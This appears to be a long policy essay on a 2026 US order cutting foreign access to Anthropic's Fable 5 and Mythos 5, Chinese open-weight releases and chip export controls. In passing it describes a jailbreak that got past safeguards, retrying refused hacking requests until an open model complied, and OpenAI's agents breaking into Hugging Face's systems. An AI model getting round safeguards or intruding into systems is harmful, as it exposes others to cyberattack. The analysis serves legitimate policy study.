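### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government and Anthropic agree that Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, but they agree on little else. Much of the government's case comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, who defended the order in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares Sacks's account with Anthropic's. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an unnamed official who had spoken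 to Politico.

| | The government and its defenders | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak produced | Something that made a "cyber weapon" operable, according to Sacks | A number of software flaws, and code showing how to exploit one of them |
| Whether other models could do the same | No public comparison | Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code |
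| What happened before the order | Officials begged for hours, and Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Officials gave only spoken evidence of a narrow technique |
| The danger | Use by military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere | Similar to that of models already on the market |

Anthropic's account is more detailed, and anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check much of it. The models that reproduced the exploit code included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older Anthropic model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable 5 for this task. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Its first statement, on the night of the ban, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic mentioned the exploit code only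 in its account of 30 June.

Officials may have worried more about what someone might find next than about what Amazon had found. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, would have given any subscriber most of what Anthropic reserved for trusted partners. Anthropic said that nobody had found one. But on launch day Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards one, The Stack reported.

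This is the best case for the order, but it does not fit the way the order ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company still expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, so blocking one narrow technique did not remove the possibility that would have justified the ban on 12 June. A ban on all foreign use was far out of proportion if that technique was the whole problem.

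Another explanation is political. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly planned no such controls on other companies' models with similar hacking ability. However, the Commerce Department lifted the ban in under three weeks, after technical talks, which it had no need to do if the goal was punishment. Semafor also reported a separate concern among officials, who thought some of the partners that had received Mythos were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

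The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria, but it took little skill to use. A government could reasonably weigh the scores differently from the company that sells the model, but both would at least be using the same criteria.

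### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular type of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This letter covered every foreigner, and no earlier one had been nearly as broad.

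Lutnick cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines in detail. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, that lets the department require a licence where an item might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick did not explain what such a service could do with these models, and the order also excluded foreign users that are not military intelligence services, such as a hospital in Toronto. The department could reply that it has to exclude all foreign users because an online service cannot identify which of them work for Chinese intelligence. But excluding them would not stop a foreign service from gaining access by recruiting an American or stealing an American's password.

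The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had skipped the consultation with other agencies and the public notice that the same section requires. Their questions, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), also covered the evidence, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the ban.

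Even if both provisions covered the models, Anthropic may not have exported anything. American rules treat sending an item abroad as an export, but when a user in Paris types a question, Anthropic's servers send back a text answer and the model's weights stay on those servers. The rules also treat releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving the weights to a French engineer in San Francisco would probably count as one, but an ordinary user never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code.

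The Commerce Department's own rules weaken its case here. It said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. Its rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The department's most promising reply concerns distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. Access that lets a rival copy much of a model's ability begins to look like a transfer of technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that reconstructing source code is also possible, though laborious, and the department does not treat that possibility as a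 release.

Rozenshtein considers another theory, that certain answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. This would justify banning those answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which is what the two sides dispute.

Rozenshtein calls the order's legal framework plausible on its face, but doubts that remote use of a model is an export. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. The Trump administration had removed another possible basis for the order in May 2025, when it scrapped a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the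 list of controlled items. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest where it covered Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights, and weakest where it covered ordinary users, who made up nearly everyone affected.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order itself barred access for some of the company's programmers, who worked in Canada, SC Media UK reported. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

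Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether using a model from abroad is an export. The government can therefore send a similar letter again, and a company that receives one will have to choose within hours between obeying an order of doubtful legality and risking prosecution.

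### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login. Internet addresses would not have helped because they show at most where someone is, and the ban applied to foreign nationals in the United States but not to Americans abroad.

Even a good check for foreign users would have left Anthropic at risk of violating the order. The company says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose it had 100 million users, half of them foreign, and a document check caught 99% of the foreigners. Half a million would still get through, and each could be a violation. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties and had less than ninety minutes to decide, so a complete shutdown was the only safe way to comply.

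The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could keep researchers away from the model whose safeguards the government wanted them to repair.

The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals, so Anthropic had to check its customers against a list but did not need to know each user's nationality. That works for a hundred institutions but not for a product sold to the public, which may be why Fable 5 came back only when the controls ended. SC Media UK attributed its return to a new system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic does not mention one in its account.

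### Allies without notice or appeal

The ban treated Britain and China alike, despite Britain's close relations with the American AI industry. Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of the few organisations to test both models before launch. The prime minister's office spent the weekend after the ban lobbying the White House for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, which credits the *Telegraph* for the quotation, added that officials were more likely to lift the ban for everyone than for one country. They lifted it for everyone two weeks later.

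In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister could say only that the government was in touch with Washington. She pointed to £1.6 billion for British AI, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. The debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also showed that Britain had no say in either the release or the withdrawal. One peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent a launch in Britain. Such a power could keep a dangerous model from British users, but it would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using the model against a British hospital.

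Another peer proposed a British model. He thought a team led by the Alan Turing Institute could train one for millions of pounds rather than billions. The minister preferred to make Britain indispensable in parts of the industry, such as chips, so that others would have a reason not to cut it off. That is a sensible aim for a medium-sized country, but Britain had no such advantage to bargain with in June.

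Two European Commission officials responded to the order, but neither announced any countermeasure. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

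France had a better opportunity because it was about to host the annual G7 summit at Evian. The six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme through which non-Americans could use advanced American models, Euronext reported. On 17 June President Emmanuel Macron also raised the matter with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The companies could do little to help him because, although they wanted foreign customers, they needed Washington's permission to serve them.

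Three days after the ban, the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, described the suspension in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as the arrival of a "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared. It recalled that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American order. The council wanted European governments to favour European suppliers, reserve part of their public computing power for frontier research and recruit foreign researchers whom American restrictions had unsettled. It warned that placing American companies' data centres in France would not prevent another shutdown, because the companies would still have to obey the American government.

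European researchers agreed that the ban was a warning but disagreed on the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted joint investment modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European countries built together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and should secure access by contract, backed by investment in data centres and credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity that Kutyniok's plan would need.

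Röttger's contracts also have a weakness, since Anthropic had contracts with its customers in June and still had to cut them off. A University of Surrey paper therefore recommends guarantees between governments, which would be worth more because the American government would itself be making the promise. Yet Britain had such an understanding with the United States about atomic research, and the McMahon Act ended most of it. Trade threats might make a guarantee more durable, but only if the ally can withhold something the United States needs.

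Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the allies had Fable 5 back by early July but still lacked the most capable models. In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from the British institute that had tested its predecessor. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, says British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. If withholding models becomes normal, Britain will lose its early knowledge of their risks as well as its access to them.

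### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary rules that followed

On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. SC Media UK reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release because of the model's capabilities. OpenAI agreed but said that such government reviews were not sustainable. The release was much like the procedure in the order of 2 June, which gave trusted partners access before everyone else, but the agencies had not yet designed the voluntary framework.

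Under the order, neither OpenAI nor anyone else would need a licence still. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its two best products in one evening. After that, a request from the White House carries more weight, whatever its legal status. Davis Wright Tremaine had foreseen something similar when it asked whether the voluntary scheme might become mandatory.

To get its models back, Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government testing and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. It also repeated its call for the government to have a legal power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process that applies equally to every developer. Amodei had called for such a power days before the ban. Anthropic complained that the ban lacked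 evidence, standards and procedure, and Congress has still not supplied any of these.

The agencies completed the framework for early access in August. It relies on the classified benchmark, so people outside the government and the companies cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A few days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director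 as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

The accord does not remove the Commerce Department's power to send another letter. The companies have accepted more scrutiny without gaining the protection of a legal procedure. Foreign governments have gained even less, since only the president and six American companies signed.

### Whether one state decides for the world

For eighteen days, the American government decided whether people everywhere could use two of the most capable models in existence. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 was better than every other model at finding and exploiting flaws, those defenders had no equal substitute.

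The whole world knew about the order within hours, but nobody punished Washington for it. The allies had no penalty that they were willing or able to impose in time. The only serious harm to Washington was commercial. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argued that the ban had damaged one of the administration's main aims, selling American AI abroad. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that removing the best models so abruptly showed the export strategy no longer mattered to those making the decisions (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). But foreign customers who move elsewhere will do so over years, which may not matter much to a government that fears a cyberattack this week.

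Those who find talk of a "kill switch" exaggerated can point out that the United States controls only companies under its own law. The June letter did not apply to any Chinese, French or British developer. Europeans lost access to two models but kept the rest, including Anthropic's older models and Kimi K2.7. France has the same power over Mistral, its leading AI company, and under the Lotus principle a state does not need foreign consent to regulate a business at home. Washington also cannot force a model on anyone, since the European Union, for example, can keep it out of its market.

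This describes the law correctly, and it puts a limit on what happened in June. The Commerce Department has a veto over American models that run on their makers' computers. How much that veto matters abroad depends on how far ahead American models are. A ban is an inconvenience if foreign models are nearly as good, but if the best American model can find flaws that no other model can, a ban determines which countries can repair their systems first. In that case, France's equal power over Mistral is little comfort, because Mistral has, in Geiping's words, "fallen far behind".

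An emergency can also be a reason to let one government act alone. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, people abroad would have been better off with the model withdrawn that night, and no international body could have acted so quickly. But Lutnick's letter did not order a worldwide withdrawal. It would have let all Americans, including criminals, keep using Fable 5, and the model was shut down worldwide only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones. A rule designed to protect everyone would have restricted the dangerous capability for all users.

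Washington could at least reverse this decision, which no government can do once it has allowed an open-weight release.

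## Open-weight releases from China

China's leading developers publish weights more readily than their American competitors, and the most capable open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, put the weights of its Kimi K3 model online in July 2026 for anyone to download. It therefore cannot switch off Kimi K3 the way Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the evening it received the Commerce Department's letter.

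### Why nobody can take a release back

After launching a closed model, its developer can still watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but users who hold the weights can often undo that training easily, and they may not even need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

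A later agreement cannot undo an open-weight release. If China and the United States banned Kimi K3 next year, Moonshot and Hugging Face, the American website that hosts the model's files, could delete their copies. Copies on private computers would remain, and inspectors would have no way to find them all. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* likewise argues that if Beijing withdrew a model after publication, the withdrawal would have no practical effect.

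Outsiders sometimes have a short time to object before a model's weights are released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and uploaded the weights eleven days later, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. In between, outsiders could try the model while Moonshot could still decide to withhold the weights. Britain's institute planned to run its hacking tests only once the weights were public, which would help defenders but come too late to affect the release.

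After a model's weights are published, governments can still regulate its use at home. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that the United States allow a model onto its market, whether Chinese or American, only if it passes tests for risks in cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control. Banks and cloud companies would obey such a rule, but it would not stop a criminal who already has a copy of the model.

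### The leading models and their distance from the frontier

How much a release matters depends on how far the model trails the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the general gap with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. The test was generous, because the open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations of the index from resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

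The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize them more for public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or attacking a website, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from longer exercises, in which a model must get through a simulated company network on its own. On one exercise, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost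 seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so Chinese developers seem to have been catching up. But two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months on its own cyber index. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, also assessed GLM-5.2 in full and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

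| Model | Developer | Weights public | How it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | Between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) on Epoch AI's general index |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Similar to a closed model five months older on AISI's short hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2 of December 2025, according to CAISI |
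| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | Near the top of industry benchmarks, according to Just Security |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | Six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index |

A model that trails the frontier can still do harm. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Price also matters to attackers. AISI estimated that a full run of one of its long exercises cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

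### Who decides in China

Chinese AI companies choose whether to publish their models' weights. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time, and some observers wondered whether officials were behind the decision. Transpacifica attributed it to business strategy because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their models. It also notes that the government already has the regulatory power to limit open releases, which suggests that officials had not considered the security risk serious enough to use it.

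Chinese law long had few rules specifically about publishing model weights. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The rules exclude developers who do not serve the Chinese public, so they regulate a public chatbot in mainland China much more closely than the download of a model abroad.

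Chinese officials have encouraged open-weight releases publicly and fairly consistently. President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading that line alone, since Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. China's generative AI rules also pair development with security. The models help China diplomatically as well. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support without models that people abroad want to use. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just before China opened its new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

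In early July, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Worry about American models such as Mythos had added to the pressure for restrictions. The talks covered both closed and open models, but any limits might apply only to future models. Moonshot still published Kimi K3 three weeks later. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it.

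### The draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Six would be banned from export, and the other 17 would need a licence. The banned technologies would include AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure and models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category of data.

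The licence for the core technology of large models, including their weights, matters most to open-weight developers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), or a place in the world's top ten. No Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold, as the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of it. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well over the size threshold. The top-ten test is very loose because a model could qualify on overall performance, safety or how often people use it, and the draft does not name a ranking body.

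The draft export controls are lenient toward open release. They exempt technology that is already public, and the ministry has promised easier procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. If "automatic" has its usual meaning in trade law, officials would learn of each release but would not normally refuse it. The exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal.

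One requirement that took effect immediately is that, until the final list appears, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the Ministry of Commerce. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, says this includes licensing model weights for use abroad, and stresses that registration is for gathering information and is not an export licence. It is less clear whether a free download counts. The form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing, but a month later Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still considered the scope of the duty unsettled.

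Companies had begun to change their behaviour before any final rule. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking ability of new models, and that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship without weights. The timing suggests that the draft rule had some effect, but the evidence is weak for Alibaba, which had kept a flagship closed months earlier for what looked like commercial reasons.

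Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models as an online service. If Beijing later made licences for weights hard to get, foreign users would have to rely on services that China could cut off, much as Washington cut off Fable 5. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now.

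### When a company's release is the act of its state

International law attributes a company's conduct to its state only in some circumstances. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, conduct is attributed to the state if the company was using governmental powers granted by law, if the state directed or controlled the conduct, or if the state later adopted it as its own.

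The threshold for control is high. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not hold the United States responsible for the crimes of the rebels it had armed, because it had not controlled the operations in which the crimes were committed. A state must also do more than praise an act to adopt it as its own. In 1980 the Court treated the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran as Iran's act because the Iranian authorities had approved it and decided to keep the hostages.

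By these standards, the release of Kimi K3 was an act of Moonshot, not of the Chinese state. Xi's general praise of open source is not an order to publish a particular model, and even a licence would only permit the release. State ownership of a developer would not by itself make a release an act of the state. A release would be an act of the state if a ministry told a company to publish the model or if a military institute published it.

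The legal consequences would still be small, because no rule forbids a state from publishing weights. The duty to prevent harm to other states is more likely to matter, since it covers private activity that a government merely allows. The new registration system could make it harder for Beijing to claim that it had no way of knowing about the danger, because the government would have a model's details on file before publication.

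Politically, the case for holding Beijing responsible is much stronger. It has the power to stop a release, has discussed using that power with the companies, and has let them go ahead. By the same reasoning, Washington is responsible for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, and Google's Gemma 4, and Paris is responsible for Mistral's models. These American models are less capable than the best Chinese ones. On Epoch's general index, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 and Kimi K2.6 about 152. But American releases helped start the Chinese industry. According to *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, many Chinese laboratories first built on open models from Meta. The United States could not have recalled those models either. Its new voluntary reviews do not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,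 it didn’t*.

### The unilateralist's curse

With so many possible publishers, caution by most of them may achieve nothing. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefit and others underestimate it. Because it takes only one actor to go ahead, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, even if all the others are correct.

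Suppose five developers each hold a model too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten equally careful developers it rises to 65%, because there are more chances for someone to make the mistake.

Developers' judgements are not independent, because they read the same research, run similar safety tests and watch what the others do. If all five relied on one test that was wrong 10% of the time, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would stay at 10%. If they relied on that test half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 25%. The calculation also covers only honest mistakes. Better information about the risk would not stop a company that publishes a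 model to win customers and gives little thought to the danger.

The same arithmetic counts against a veto. Suppose the model would do more good than harm, five governments must all approve it, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. A majority vote makes both kinds of error less likely, since three of the five would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%. This is a decent argument for collective decisions, but not for giving every powerful member a veto.

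A government that wrongly blocks a model can reverse its decision a month later, though it loses whatever good the model would have done in the meantime, whereas nobody can undo a wrongful release of the weights. This justifies more caution about publishing weights than about offering the same model as a service.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that an actor who alone wants to proceed should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it may be wrong. A national licence can enforce similar restraint within one country. If the Chinese government had to approve every large release, five Chinese companies would become one decision-maker. The US and French governments would still decide separately, as would any other government whose companies had caught up.

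### Whether open release spreads risk or independence

Defenders and opponents of open release often start from the same fact, that nobody can withdraw the model. This is a danger to a hospital worried about hackers, but the main attraction for a company in India or France that lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June. AISI worries about misuse but also lists benefits, including that users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and depend on it without fear that the provider will change it or shut it down.

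When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a safety researcher, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different users, since a technology company with its own engineers can put a new model to work within hours but most potential victims can't. CrowdStrike, a security company, has reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

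Trusted defenders who get access to a closed model first have perhaps four to seven months to find and repair flaws before an open equivalent appears. In June the American government took that access away from every foreign defender.

Chinese models give the countries that rely on them real but incomplete independence. Shivam writes that open weights give Indian businesses using DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen more control over costs, data and how they run the model, but that the draft rules leave them unsure about future releases and commercial use. Thorbecke thinks a cut-off could hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than the Chinese industry. A firm in Bangalore can keep the copy it has for as long as it likes, but within a year that copy may be well behind what its competitors use.

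A firm that wants to run Kimi K3 without depending on Beijing or on an American cloud company also needs the hardware. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any single AI chip has. The firm must therefore buy a whole rack of advanced chips, and the United States controls who may have the best of those.

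## Economic pressure: chips, rare earths and the European market

The United States can decide who gets the best AI chips because American companies design them and American machines help to make them. China has similar control over rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. The European Union has a large market in which AI companies want to sell. All three have used these positions to pressure others without needing the UN's approval. Economic pressure is the most realistic way, short of force, for a state to penalize the United States or China for acting alone on AI.

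### How American rules follow a chip abroad

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips to China, and normally refused them. It also restricted the machines that make such chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce them. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. BIS called the chip control unilateral, and promised to replace it if an international export control group adopted its own.

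A ban covering only shipments from the United States would have achieved little, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. BIS used the foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign goods under American law if American technology helped to produce them. If a Chinese company orders an AI chip from a Taiwanese factory that etches it with American machines, the factory needs a licence from BIS to ship the chip, even though it never enters the United States.

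The United States can cut off a foreign chip factory that does not comply with its demands from American machines, spare parts and engineers, even though the Lotus principle bars it from sending officers into the factory without permission. The threat works only while the factory cannot replace them. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, nearly every Chinese chip factory depended on American equipment, and the 2022 U.S. export rule named 11 types of machine that had no foreign substitute.

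### Why Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan

The 2022 foreign product rule covered chips but not the machines that make them, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could have sold China the equipment that American firms no longer could. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Companies in those countries had avoided some of these products because American rivals were too strong, but sales to China without that competition might have funded the research needed to develop them.

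The Netherlands and Japan had more leverage over China than the United States did. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese firms made more than 99% of the main types of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Since that year, the Dutch government had refused to license exports of the most advanced machines to China, following American lobbying.

Washington imposed its export controls before it had an agreement with the Netherlands or Japan, because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could and American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear a burden they had avoided themselves. The two countries agreed to join the controls in late January 2023, though some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding". All three governments kept the terms quiet, probably because they feared Chinese retaliation. Japan's controls covered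 23 types of equipment from July 2023 and did not mention China, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*.

An agreement among three governments falls far short of multilateral approval. But either the Netherlands or Japan could have ruined the American policy by refusing to agree, so each had far more influence over it than Britain had over the withdrawal of Fable 5.

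### Four years of changing rules

American policy has changed direction several times since 2022, and some of the changes had little to do with security.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips, including those bound for Chinese companies' operations in third countries |
| December 2024 | Foreign product rule extended to chip-making machines |
| January 2025 | The Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for advanced chips worldwide |
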